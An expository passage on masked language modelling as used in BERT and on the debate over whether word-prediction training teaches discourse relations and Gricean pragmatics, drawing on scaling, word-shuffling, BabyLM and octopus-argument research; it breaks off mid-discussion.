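# Masked language modelling and what language models learn about discourse and pragmatics

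## What masked language modelling trains, and what discourse and pragmatics are

Masked language modelling (MLM) is a way of training a language model, a neural network that assigns probabilities to words in a text. A training program hides some of the words, and the model learns to predict them from the visible words on both sides. The method spread after Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google used it in *BERT* (2018) to train a model of the same name, which set new records on eleven language-processing tasks. The main alternative is left-to-right language modelling, also called causal or autoregressive, in which a model learns to predict each word from the words before it, as OpenAI's GPT models do. Both methods are pre-training objectives, quantities that a training procedure minimises on raw text before anyone trains the model on instructions or tasks. Neither needs human labels, since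 the text supplies the right answers.

Some researchers hold that masked language modelling teaches grammar and some word meaning but little about discourse (how sentences connect) or pragmatics (what speakers mean beyond their words). Others attribute the weak results to small models, limited data or badly designed tests. The disagreement depends on what the training measures and what a model would have to know to count as competent in discourse or pragmatics.

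### How BERT learns from hidden words

BERT takes in text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. The training program picks 15% of the token positions in each stretch of text at random, or about 77 positions in a stretch of 512 tokens, the longest BERT accepts. It replaces the token at a picked position with a special mask symbol 80% of the time and with a random token 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10%. In an example from Devlin and colleagues, the program picks the last word of "my dog is hairy". The model usually receives "my dog is" followed by the mask symbol, but sometimes it receives "my dog is apple" or the original sentence. In each case it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary at that position, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of "hairy".

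Devlin and colleagues used the mixture partly because the mask symbol never appears in the texts to which people later apply the model. The mixture also makes BERT build a representation of every token in its context, since any visible token could be a replacement or one that BERT must predict. The exact proportions have a fairly small effect. When the mask symbol was used every time, the model scored 84.3% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, compared with 84.2% for the mixture. The mixture did help when they froze the network and used its internal states to find names in text, raising the score from 94.0 to 94.9 out of 100.

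BERT is a Transformer, a network built in layers. Each layer recomputes a list of numbers for every position by mixing in information from other positions, an operation called attention. BERT's attention runs in both directions, so if no words were hidden, the model could copy the answer instead of predicting it. Even if each position could not attend to itself, the numbers for "dog" would absorb information about "hairy" in the first layer and return it in the second. Left-to-right models prevent this by blocking attention to later positions, while MLM removes the word itself. Copying would work in the few picked positions that keep their word, but nothing distinguishes them from the ones that hold a random token.

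The quantity that training minimises is the loss. Write $x_i$ for the original token at position $i$, $M$ for the set of picked positions, and $\tilde{x}$ for the altered text that the model receives. The MLM loss is

$$L_{\text{MLM}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

or, in words, the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the right tokens. With natural logarithms, a model that gives "hairy" a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that gives it 0.01 adds 4.6. Devlin and colleagues average over the picked positions instead of summing, which changes the scale of the number and little else. The left-to-right loss for a text of $T$ tokens is

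$$L_{\text{LTR}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a five-token text with the first and third tokens hidden. The MLM loss has two terms, one for each hidden token, and the model predicts both from the second, fourth and fifth tokens. The left-to-right loss has five terms, one for each token in the text, and the model predicts each token from those before it.

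MLM therefore extracts fewer predictions from the same text. Devlin and colleagues found that it converged slightly more slowly than a left-to-right version, but overtook it in accuracy on MNLI almost immediately. There is no fundamental reason to hide 15% of the tokens. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried shares from 20% to 50% and found that the best one varied with model size and task. A left-to-right model can generate text one token at a time, because the product of its token probabilities is the probability of the whole text. MLM probabilities do not combine in this way, because the model guesses each hidden token separately. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* that models like BERT need special fine-tuning or decoding schemes to generate text. Masked diffusion language models, which are trained with a hidden share that varies from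 none to all of the tokens, do not have this limitation.

Neither formula has a term for reasons, topics or intentions. A model acquires knowledge of such things only so far as the knowledge improves its guess at some word. The training text does contain them. Devlin and colleagues used 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia, and they considered it critical to keep documents whole instead of shuffling their sentences. For 90% of the training steps, though, BERT received stretches of only 128 tokens, about a paragraph. (It also had a second objective, guessing whether one stretch of text really followed another.)

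### What discourse knowledge includes

Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain discourse in their widely used textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, by comparing two pairs of sentences. In one pair, the first sentence says that Jane travelled from Paris to Istanbul by train, and the second, "She had to attend a conference", gives the reason. If the second sentence is "She likes spinach" instead, the reader looks for a connection, perhaps a spinach shortage in France. Reason is a discourse relation, a link between two stretches of text. Other discourse relations include cause, contrast and sequence.

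A connective is a word or phrase that signals such a relation, such as "because", "but", "so" or "after". Some connectives are ambiguous, such as "since", which can signal either cause or time, and writers often use no connective at all. The Penn Discourse Treebank, a body of English text with relations marked by hand, contains about 18,000 relations with an explicit connective and 16,000 without one. For the second group, the annotators supplied a connective that the writer could have used. Explicit connectives are rarer in Chinese, where they mark only 22% of relations, according to Jurafsky and Martin.

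Readers must also track what words refer to across sentences. In an example from the lecture notes for *CS447*, a natural language processing course at the University of Illinois, John goes to a café called Einstein's for lunch. The café is closed, and "That made him angry". The reader must work out that "the cafe" is Einstein's and "him" is John. "That" is harder because it refers to the whole fact that the café was closed. Writers make this easier by keeping the same people and things in focus for several sentences. Jurafsky and Martin show how quickly a passage loses coherence when it jumps from John to Jenny to a piano shop to a living room and back.

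Relations also nest, which gives a whole text its structure. In a magazine paragraph that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, one sentence states that Mars has frigid weather, and everything after it is evidence for that statement. The evidence contains a contrast, which in turn contains an explanation. On a larger scale, a scientific article has methods and results, and a persuasive essay has a claim, supporting premises and replies to objections.

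Coherent sentences also tend to share vocabulary. A passage about building a house, for example, may contain "chimney", "garret" and "window" close together. A model can learn which words occur together without learning which relation holds between two sentences, so discourse knowledge is hard to test.

### What pragmatic competence includes

Pragmatic competence is the ability to work out from context what a speaker means beyond the literal content. Much of the research starts from a theory by the philosopher Paul Grice. Talk, Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, observed, is usually a joint effort, and hearers assume a cooperative speaker whose contributions suit "the accepted purpose or direction of the talk exchange". He set out what cooperation involves in maxims under four headings:

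- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Hearers use the maxims to reason from what a speaker says to what the speaker must think. In one of Grice's examples, a motorist standing beside a car says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The remark would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so he must think it is or may be open, and he can expect the motorist to see this. Something a speaker conveys in this way without saying it is called an implicature. A speaker can also produce an implicature by openly breaking a maxim. For example, a teacher recommending a pupil for a philosophy job writes only that his English is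 excellent and his attendance regular. The teacher plainly knows more and knows that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

Under Grice's definition of implicature, the speaker must think that the hearer can work out the unspoken part. A full account of an implicature therefore includes what the speaker and hearer suppose about each other, as well as the words.

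Grice inferred that implicatures can be cancelled, because a speaker may decline to cooperate, and this gives a test for them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, "Some athletes smoke" normally conveys that not all athletes do. The speaker can add "Indeed, all do" without contradiction, but not "Indeed, none do", which contradicts what she literally said. Context can also cancel an implicature. If she says "Some athletes smoke" when asked whether all athletes smoke, she conveys instead that she does not know about the rest.

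A presupposition is information that a speaker takes for granted, and particular words and constructions mark it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the sentence "China has stopped stockpiling metals", which takes for granted that China used to stockpile them. This assumption normally survives when the sentence is turned into a question or a denial, whereas an ordinary consequence of the sentence would not. A speaker can't comfortably say that China has stopped stockpiling metals but never stockpiled any. After a denial, however, the speaker can withdraw the assumption by saying that China hasn't stopped because it never started.

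Pragmatics also covers indirect requests. Someone at dinner who asks "Can you reach the salt?" wants the salt, and a guest who only answers "yes" has not understood the request. Grice defined implicature for statements only, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature* describes a wider use of the term that includes questions. For example, a man who answers "How do you feel?" with "How do I look?" means that he feels terrible.

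Discourse and pragmatics overlap but are not the same. In "Jane took the train because she had a conference", the word "because" marks the relation between the clauses, and a reader can understand it without working out any implicature. "Some athletes smoke", said on its own, carries an implicature but has no second sentence to relate to. "Jane got into bed and brushed her teeth" involves both discourse and pragmatics. Pandia, Cong and Ettinger (2021) take this example from the linguist Robyn Carston in *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives*. Readers assume that the two events happened in that order. The order is a discourse relation, called sequence, and also an implicature, because the speaker can add that Jane actually brushed her teeth first.

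Connectives such as "therefore" are a borderline case. A speaker who says "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave" is committed to the view that the man's being brave follows from his being English, but Grice denied that the speaker has strictly said so. The suggestion comes from the meaning of "therefore", and the speaker cannot cancel it. Grice called this a conventional implicature. From here on, "implicature" means the conversational kind, which a speaker can cancel.

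### Four blanks in one passage

A short passage shows how differently hidden words draw on these kinds of knowledge:

> Nadia lent her bicycle to Tom. He promised to bring it back on Friday, but on Saturday the shed was still empty. "Have you forgotten something?" she asked him.

If the training program hides "to", the grammar of "lend" almost determines the missing word, and the model can predict it from the clause alone. If the program hides "shed", the missing word must be a noun, and "empty" narrows the choice to places and containers. The bicycle in the previous sentence then makes "shed" or "garage" more likely than "fridge". This prediction requires knowledge of word meanings and some sense of the topic, and a good record of which words occur together would supply most of what is needed.

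The pronoun "He" is harder to predict, because "She" would be just as grammatical. To choose by meaning, a model has to represent that borrowers return what they borrow and that Tom is the borrower. It could also match the pronoun to the nearest name and be right by luck. If the opening were "Nadia borrowed a bicycle from Tom", the next sentence would begin with "She", and matching the nearest name would give the wrong pronoun, but identifying the borrower would still work.

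When "but" is hidden, "and" also fits the grammar. "But" is the better choice because a promise to return the bicycle on Friday leads readers to expect it in the shed on Saturday, and it isn't there. To choose "but" for this reason, a model must combine the promise, the two days and the state of the shed. Again, a model could use a simpler clue, since "still" often appears in clauses that begin with "but".

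The most important thing in the last sentence is that Nadia wants her bicycle back, but no blank corresponds to it. A model could restore "forgotten" from the wording of the question without representing the request. The request could still affect the loss indirectly. If the story later said that Tom brought the bicycle round that evening, a model that had recognised the request would be more likely to predict "brought". Much of the dispute between the two sides is about how often ordinary text offers such help and whether training makes use of it.

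### Cloze tests, probing and fine-tuning

Researchers examine what a model has learned in three ways, and the results are not interchangeable. In a cloze test, they leave the model unchanged and infer what it has learned from the probabilities it gives to words in a blank. Pandia and colleagues chose this method to find out what models learn from pre-training alone. However, a model may favour a common connective everywhere and be right whenever it fits, so they used matched pairs of items and measured pair accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model gets both items right. A model that always prefers "but" to "so" gets half of these items right but has a pair accuracy of zero.

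Probing means training a small classifier on a model's internal states while the model stays fixed. Success shows that the states hold the information the classifier needs, but not that the model uses it to predict words. A powerful classifier may also have learned part of the task by itself. Devlin and colleagues did something similar to probing when they trained a fairly large classifier to find names from BERT's frozen states. It scored 96.1, compared with 96.4 when they trained the whole network.

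In the last procedure, fine-tuning, researchers continue to train all of the model's parameters on labelled examples of a task. This shows what a pre-trained model can readily learn. A high score therefore reflects both pre-training and the labelled examples, which can be numerous. MNLI, for instance, supplies 392,000. Pandia and colleagues add that a fine-tuned model may again rely on shallow clues. A model can, without contradiction, fail a cloze test on connectives, pass a probe for discourse relations and do well after fine-tuning.

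### Three claims to keep apart

Critics of MLM sometimes argue that hiding scattered words and guessing each one separately limits what a model learns, and that a left-to-right model of equal size, trained on the same text, should do better on discourse and pragmatics. The earliest comparison neither supports nor refutes this claim. Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version of BERT on the same data, and after fine-tuning it did worse on every task they compared. On SQuAD, where a model must find the answer to a question in a passage, it scored 77.8, against 87.9 for the masked version. But a model that can use context on both sides of a word has an obvious advantage in marking where an answer begins and ends, and none of these tasks isolates discourse relations or implicature.

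A broader claim is that the limitation comes from word prediction of any kind. If so, switching from masking to left-to-right prediction won't help, and neither will more text. The model would need a different training signal, such as an objective aimed at the relations between sentences, or contact with people who react to what it says. Pandia and colleagues lean towards this claim when they write that word prediction objectives "may not suffice" for pragmatic reasoning. But they tested only masked models, because a model needs the words to the right of a blank to predict a connective there. Their results fit the narrower claim about masking equally well.

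The remaining claim is that word prediction, masked or not, can teach discourse and pragmatics, but the models that failed were too small or had too little text. The larger BERT has 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Even among models no larger than this, size made a difference, with accuracy on MNLI rising from 77.9% with three layers to 86.6% with twenty-four. To decide between this claim and the other two, researchers have to compare training objectives at equal model size and with equal data, then keep the objective fixed while increasing both. They also have to test base models, which have had only pre-training. Otherwise a success may come from post-training, the later training on instructions, demonstrations or human preferences, rather than from word prediction.

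## The argument that the training signal is too weak

When BERT and RoBERTa, a later version trained on about nine times as much text, predict a hidden connective wrongly, their first choice is often "and". According to Pandia and colleagues, "and" is among the safest guesses because it fits so many contexts. They suggest that masked models predict reasonably well by defaulting to versatile connectives and relying on clues from grammar and nearby vocabulary. If so, training has few errors left to correct, and nothing forces the model to learn to infer what a speaker means.

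Pandia and colleagues offer this as a possible cause of the poor results on their controlled tests, but did not test it directly. Based on this explanation, they suggest making the shallow clues less reliable during training, adding a training signal that carries more meaning, or both.

### The premises

Stated in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Training changes a model only in ways that help it predict hidden words.
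2. Most hidden words follow from grammar, word meaning and topic. Few depend on a discourse relation or on what a speaker intends.
3. Where a hidden word does depend on such things, shallow clues still predict it fairly well.
4. A model with limited text and a limited number of parameters learns whatever lowers its loss most, and may never learn what lowers it only slightly.

If few words depend on pragmatic reasoning, and shallow clues already predict most of those words, then pragmatic reasoning can lower the average loss only slightly. A model trained this way should end up with good grammar, a fair knowledge of word meanings and poor pragmatics.

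If the argument is right, it counts against word prediction of any kind, not just masked prediction. A left-to-right model predicts every connective in a text instead of 15% of them, but it also predicts every other word, so connectives make up the same share of its predictions.

The premise about limited text and parameters is the easiest to doubt. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) uses this tendency, called simplicity bias, to explain how masked models acquire grammar. But learning simple patterns first does not show that a model stops before it reaches the harder ones.

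### An illustrative calculation

The figures below are invented, and serve only to show how small the signal might be. Suppose that one token in 50 is a connective. A text of 512 tokens with 15% hidden then has about 77 blanks, of which about 1.5 are connectives. Suppose also that a model with only shallow clues has an average loss of 1.6 nats on those connectives. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) This corresponds to giving the right connective a probability of about 0.20. Pragmatic reasoning cuts the loss to 1.2 nats, a probability of about 0.30. Averaged over all the blanks, the saving is

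$$\frac{1.5 \times (1.6 - 1.2)}{77} \approx 0.008 \text{ nats}$$

If the average loss over all blanks were 2 nats, this would be an improvement of 0.4%. The model could gain as much by predicting all the other hidden words slightly better, for example by raising a probability of 0.500 to 0.504. Hiding more of the text would not help, since hiding 30% of the tokens would double both the number of hidden connectives and the total number of blanks.

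However, a training signal that is small on average can still be large in total. At the same rate, BERT's 3.3 billion words contain 66 million connectives, and a single pass with 15% of the tokens hidden hides about ten million of them. Each hidden connective produces its own correction to the model. The other hidden tokens dilute these corrections in the average, but cancel them only if they push the same parameters in the opposite direction. Large models do learn many facts that barely affect the average loss, such as the name of a small town's river, which may matter to only a handful of hidden tokens in billions of words.

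The calculation may also count the wrong words. Pronouns, verbs and names can depend on discourse too, as "brought" does in a story where someone has asked for her bicycle back, so the true signal may be larger. But many connectives can be predicted from grammar or set phrases without any reasoning, which would make it smaller. The arithmetic gives a reason to expect that models learn pragmatics late, but whether they learn it at all depends on what happens as the amount of text grows.

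### How much text masked models need

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) measured this growth for several kinds of knowledge. It tested twelve RoBERTa-style models, three each trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. It also tested the standard RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words, and three untrained networks as a baseline.

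They tested the models by probing, by fine-tuning and with BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 pairs of English sentences. The sentences in a BLiMP pair differ by a single edit, and only one of them is acceptable. A model is right if it gives that one the higher probability. For fine-tuning they chose five tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The abilities appeared at very different points:

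| Ability | Method | Amount of text |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax, such as parts of speech and links between words | Probing | About 90% of the improvement by 10 million words |
| Semantics, such as who did what to whom | Probing | Still rising slightly after 100 million |
| Telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones | BLiMP | Most of the improvement between 1 million and 100 million |
| Resolving pronouns by common sense | Probing | A clear rise only between 1 billion and 30 billion |
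| Language-understanding tasks | Fine-tuning | Fastest rise mostly after 1 billion, with most tasks still improving at 30 billion |

Masked models learn grammar. After training on 100 million words, they came within 9 points of human accuracy on the BLiMP grammar benchmark, and more text added only 6 points. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* tracked masked models during training and found that the loss fell abruptly when their attention began to follow the grammatical links between words. Correct judgements on difficult sentences came soon afterwards. Learning grammar therefore has a visible effect on the loss, whereas learning pragmatics does not, according to the weak-signal argument.

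The models also needed more text to learn some grammatical rules than others. They learned agreement, as in "the dogs bark", almost entirely between 1 million and 10 million words. They needed up to 100 million to learn the rules for questions and relative clauses, where a word such as "what" can stand far from its verb. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to distance and frequency, since many sentences contain several cases of agreement and few contain the longer links. The models needed more text for rarer patterns, as the weak-signal argument predicts, but they did learn them.

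One group of BLiMP items fits the pessimistic view better. English speakers accept "Nobody ate more than two cookies" but find "Nobody ate at least two cookies" odd. No model learned to distinguish such quantifiers reliably, even when trained on 30 billion words, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the distinctions may require pragmatic knowledge that is hard to learn. However, this is only one of BLiMP's twelve categories, and the pragmatic explanation is a conjecture.

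The late improvement on SuperGLUE has at least two possible explanations. Zhang and colleagues propose that the tasks need common sense, which people acquire mostly from experience outside language but a model must extract from text. Alternatively, a model may represent grammatical information long before it uses it well. In earlier experiments, some of the same researchers found that RoBERTa learned to extract many linguistic features from little text, but needed orders of magnitude more text before it relied on those features over superficial ones. If the same holds for discourse, a probe could find a discourse relation in the model's states well before that relation affected its predictions.

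The amount of text may also matter less than the amount of training. Zhang and colleagues report a conflicting result from Google's T5 models, which did about as well on SuperGLUE and other tasks with 500 million words as with 34 billion. The T5 researchers trained for the same number of steps in each case, repeating the smaller texts, whereas the RoBERTa models with less text had stopped early. T5 also differs from RoBERTa in design and training method, which could also explain the conflicting results. But if repetition can replace fresh text, a rare and weak signal is less of an obstacle than one would expect from the number of distinct examples.

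None of these tests isolates discourse relations or implicature. The closest is CommitmentBank, one of the five SuperGLUE tasks, in which the model judges whether a writer is committed to a claim embedded in, for example, a question or a denial. This resembles the test for presupposition. CommitmentBank was the only one of the five tasks on which performance may have levelled off by 30 billion words, which fits poorly with the idea that models always learn pragmatics last. But the models had been fine-tuned on labelled examples, which may explain the result.

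There is some evidence that training on more text can fail to improve a model's knowledge of discourse. *Pretraining with Contrastive Sentence Objectives Improves Discourse Performance of Language Models* (Iter, Guu and colleagues, 2020) reports that RoBERTa averaged 51.4% on DiscoEval, a set of discourse tests, while a BERT of similar size trained on less text averaged 57.7%. But RoBERTa's developers had also dropped BERT's second training objective, predicting whether two stretches of text were consecutive, so the lower score may have nothing to do with the amount of text.

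### Pre-training on shuffled sentences

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) provide the most striking support for the premise that models can achieve much with shallow clues. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, they pre-trained RoBERTa models on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within each sentence so that no word kept its original position. Such a model can learn which words occur together but has little access to grammar. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary sentences and compared it with a model pre-trained on normal text.

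The shuffled model's accuracy was only 3.3 points lower on average. Its score on MNLI fell from 86.1% to 82.6%. PAWS, which asks whether two sentences made of nearly the same words have the same meaning, was designed to require knowledge of word order, yet the score on it fell only from 94.5% to 89.7%. Shuffling blocks of four words instead of single words cut the average loss to 1.3 points.

Knowledge of which words occur together accounted for much of the success. As a control, Sinha and colleagues pre-trained another model on words drawn at random according to their frequency, so neighbouring words had no connection to each other. This model scored an average of 18 points below the normal model.

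Shuffling reduced accuracy much more when the models were not fine-tuned. Sinha and colleagues hid a verb and compared the probabilities of its singular and plural forms in sentences where another noun stood between the verb and its subject. The normal model was right 91% of the time and the shuffled model 59%, where guessing gives 50%. On a set of artificial sentence pairs, accuracy fell from 88% to 71%. (A third set showed almost no difference, but the results varied widely between training runs.) Masked pre-training on normal text had therefore taught the model grammar that it could not have learned from word co-occurrence, and most of the fine-tuned tasks barely required that grammar.

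The probing results were misleading. A classifier trained to recover the grammatical links between words scored 80% on the normal model's states and 69% on the shuffled model's. It scored 74% on the states of the model that had seen only random words and so had no sentence structure to learn from. Much of the classifier's success must have come from its own training.

Sinha and colleagues allow two interpretations. The tests may be too easy to reveal linguistic ability, or understanding language may depend less on sentence structure than linguists suppose and more on knowledge of the world, much of which a model can infer from word co-occurrence. Under the first interpretation, high scores after fine-tuning are poor evidence that a model understands discourse. Under the second, shallow clues would be a larger part of understanding than the word "shallow" suggests.

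### Objections to the shuffling result

The experiment shows what certain tests require, but not what masking can teach. Sinha and colleagues found that models could learn word order during fine-tuning. When the researchers also shuffled the fine-tuning examples, accuracy dropped noticeably on most tasks but hardly changed on two. The shuffling also moved words only within their own sentences, so a model could still learn that one topic tends to follow another, or that sentences containing "however" tend to follow sentences of a certain kind. The result therefore provides little evidence about relations between sentences.

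The shuffling was also less thorough than it looked. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, point out that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens. The pieces of a long word therefore stayed together in order, which taught the model to attend to neighbouring positions. Short sentences often kept some of their original word pairs by chance. Sentence length also carried some information, because some words are more common in short sentences.

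To measure what remained, Ravishankar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from the models' states which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80% of the time for the normal model and 72% for the shuffled one. It did no better than guessing for a model with no information about word positions.

Their other objection concerns the choice of tasks. One of their examples is "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." To work out who "he" is, a reader must know who explained the theory to whom, and in English the order of the words shows this. Sid and Mark are equally likely to explain things, so word co-occurrence is no help. Shuffled pre-training did little harm on COPA, the first task below, but much more on the others, which depend more heavily on context:

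| Task | Normal text | Shuffled text |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the cause or effect of an event (COPA) | 61.6 | 59.7 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 77.6 | 72.4 |
| Pronouns that need common sense (Winograd schemas) | 73.5 | 62.9 |
| A larger set of such pronouns (WinoGrande) | 62.9 | 55.7 |
| Finding a missing name in a news article (ReCoRD) | 73.5 | 61.1 |

On the Winograd schemas, the shuffled model did no better than the one pre-trained on random words, which scored 65.1. Fine-tuning did not make up for the missing word order. WinoGrande and ReCoRD exclude items that a model could solve from superficial associations, and Ravishankar and colleagues think this helps to explain the large losses there. These results weaken the premise that shallow clues are nearly enough. Ordinary masked pre-training had taught the model something useful for following a passage, which earlier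 tests had failed to detect.

Other work supports a narrower version of the original claim. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a language model to guess the original order of jumbled sentences. Performance on most of the usual tasks fell slightly or not at all with the guessed order, so a model can often work out how words fit together from the words alone. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on language models, concludes that word order is unnecessary for understanding many sentences but essential in a minority of cases, which include the Sid and Mark example.

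The survey also reports that small masked models predict hidden words about equally well with and without information about word positions, particularly when few words are hidden. When most of a sentence is visible, the visible words are often enough to identify the hidden ones, whatever their order. *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking* (2022) reports that order becomes more important as a larger share of the words is hidden. The training signal may therefore be weak partly because too little text is hidden, which developers can change.

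### Later results with small amounts of text

Both experiments used models that are small by present standards, but research on training with little text has continued. The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train models on no more than 100 million words, an amount typical of human language learning. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models again learned grammar early. BLiMP scores rose steadily during training, and some entries were comparable to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Scores on EWoK, which the organisers describe as a test of pragmatic, commonsense and discourse knowledge, stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. EWoK mainly tests knowledge of how the world works, so it is only an indirect test of pragmatics.

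The same imbalance appears with both ways of predicting words. Edman and Fraser (2025), in *Mask and You Shall Receive*, list scores for two of the competition's baseline models, each trained on 10 million words. One learned mostly from left-to-right prediction and the other mostly from masking:

| Test | Mostly left-to-right | Mostly masked | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 71.7 | 70.4 | 48.8 |
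| EWoK | 49.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Training raised grammar scores by more than 20 points but left EWoK scores unchanged. At this scale, the weakness therefore comes from training on word prediction with little text, and switching from masked to left-to-right prediction does not remove it.

More recent results show that some abilities involving long contexts improve quickly with more text. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained left-to-right models on 10 million to 100 million words and looked for the best model size for each amount. From the smallest amount to the largest, the best standard models improved from 70% to 80% on BLiMP and from 12% to 50% on LAMBADA. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, chosen so that a reader needs the whole passage to predict it. Gülbahar and colleagues counted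 an answer as right if it was among the model's top five guesses. EWoK scores, which they reported for models that reuse the same layer many times, rose only from 52% to 55%.

The LAMBADA result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the weak-signal argument, because it shows that word prediction can teach models to use distant context with far less text than BERT had. It doesn't show that they learn pragmatics, since a model can often find the missing word by tracking which people and things the passage has mentioned, without inferring why anyone said anything. Charpentier and colleagues describe a study by Askari and others that tested whether BabyLM models are sensitive to Grice's maxims. Models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children, but the ability improved with scale, as it would if the signal were weak but usable.

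## The argument that text alone does not show what speakers intend

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system that learns only from text has no way to learn meaning, however much text it receives. This is a stronger claim than saying that the training signal for pragmatics is weak, since more text might make up for a weak signal. Their argument applies to any system trained only to predict strings, "sequentially or not", so it covers both BERT and left-to-right models.

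### Form, conventional meaning and intent

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between forms and communicative intents. The relation is a set of pairs $(e, i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is something a speaker can use it to achieve, such as getting someone to open a window. Understanding an expression means retrieving $i$ from $e$. Intents concern things outside language, which can be abstract, like a bank account.

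Conventional meaning lies between the two and stays the same wherever people use the expression. A hearer first recovers the conventional meaning, then works out the intent from the situation and from guesses about the speaker's state of mind. In an example that Bender and Koller take from the psychologist Herbert Clark, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon for the camera". The hearer must know who Napoleon was and also realise that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat, which takes pragmatic competence. Bender and Koller claim that text alone teaches neither conventional meanings nor intents.

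Their argument has three premises:

1. Meaning links expressions to intents, and intents concern things outside language.
2. The data for word prediction contain expressions but no intents.
3. A learner that sees only one side of a relation cannot work out the relation.

The first premise is a definition, and the conclusion depends on which definition is used. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a model's representations can arguably carry meaning if meaning includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, as well as reference to things in the world. The second premise is true of raw text, in which nobody has labelled the writers' intents. The third is the most open to doubt, because intents affect what people write and may leave evidence in the text. Bender and Koller themselves describe conversation as a "projection" of the speakers' intents into linguistic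 form. The two sides disagree about how much a learner can recover of those intents from the form alone.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

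O may get through small talk, whose purpose is mainly social. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it can answer "Cool idea, great job!" because B answered similar messages that way. A may accept this reply, but only because A interprets it as meaningful. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller expect O to fail here, because the task requires connecting words to objects, as well as reasoning and creativity.

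They gave the bear question to GPT-2, a left-to-right model from 2019, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" One bad answer from an early model is weak evidence for a claim about what is possible in principle. Good answers from today's assistants don't refute the claim either, because post-training adds information that raw text lacks.

Two simpler examples don't require the model to be creative. In one, a model learns from all the Java code on GitHub, and someone then asks it to run a program. In the other, a model learns from English text and, separately, from unlabelled photographs, and someone then asks it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are unfair, because the training data don't include what programs output or which words go with which picture. In their view, ordinary text has the same gap.

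The coconut and dog examples concern reference, the connection between words and things. Although Bender and Koller's definition of meaning also covers intent, a learner could lack reference and still have some pragmatic competence. In Grice's example, a motorist says he is out of petrol and is told that there is a garage round the corner. An octopus that had read thousands of similar exchanges could learn that people usually reply with thanks, and that they complain if the garage turns out to be shut. It could then treat the remark about the garage as an offer of help without ever having seen a garage. Conversely, a system that could identify a coconut in a photograph might still fail to recognise hints.

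Several recent replies to the octopus argument address only reference. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points to evidence that researchers can map text models' representations of words onto vision models' representations accurately enough to retrieve the right visual concept. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines the idea that a model's internal states could represent things because the relations among the states match the relations among the things. If these replies succeed, O knows more about coconuts than Bender and Koller allow, but the replies leave open whether O can infer what a speaker is hinting at. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers remain deeply divided over whether language models understand what they read and write.

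Bender and Koller also reject the suggestion that enough text would solve the problem. They argue that people keep forming new intents, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This argument assumes that O memorises rather than generalises. Masked models can judge the grammar of sentences they have never seen, so they do generalise about grammar, and they might generalise about intents too.

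### What a learner can recover from assertions

Bender and Koller discuss one way text might reveal meaning. Programmers often write tests into their code, such as "x = 3" followed by "assert x == 3", which stops the program with an error if x is not 3. They expect their assertions to hold, so the text shows which expressions have equal values. Ordinary sentences may provide similar evidence, since people prefer to say what they believe. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much meaning a perfect learner could recover from such assertions.

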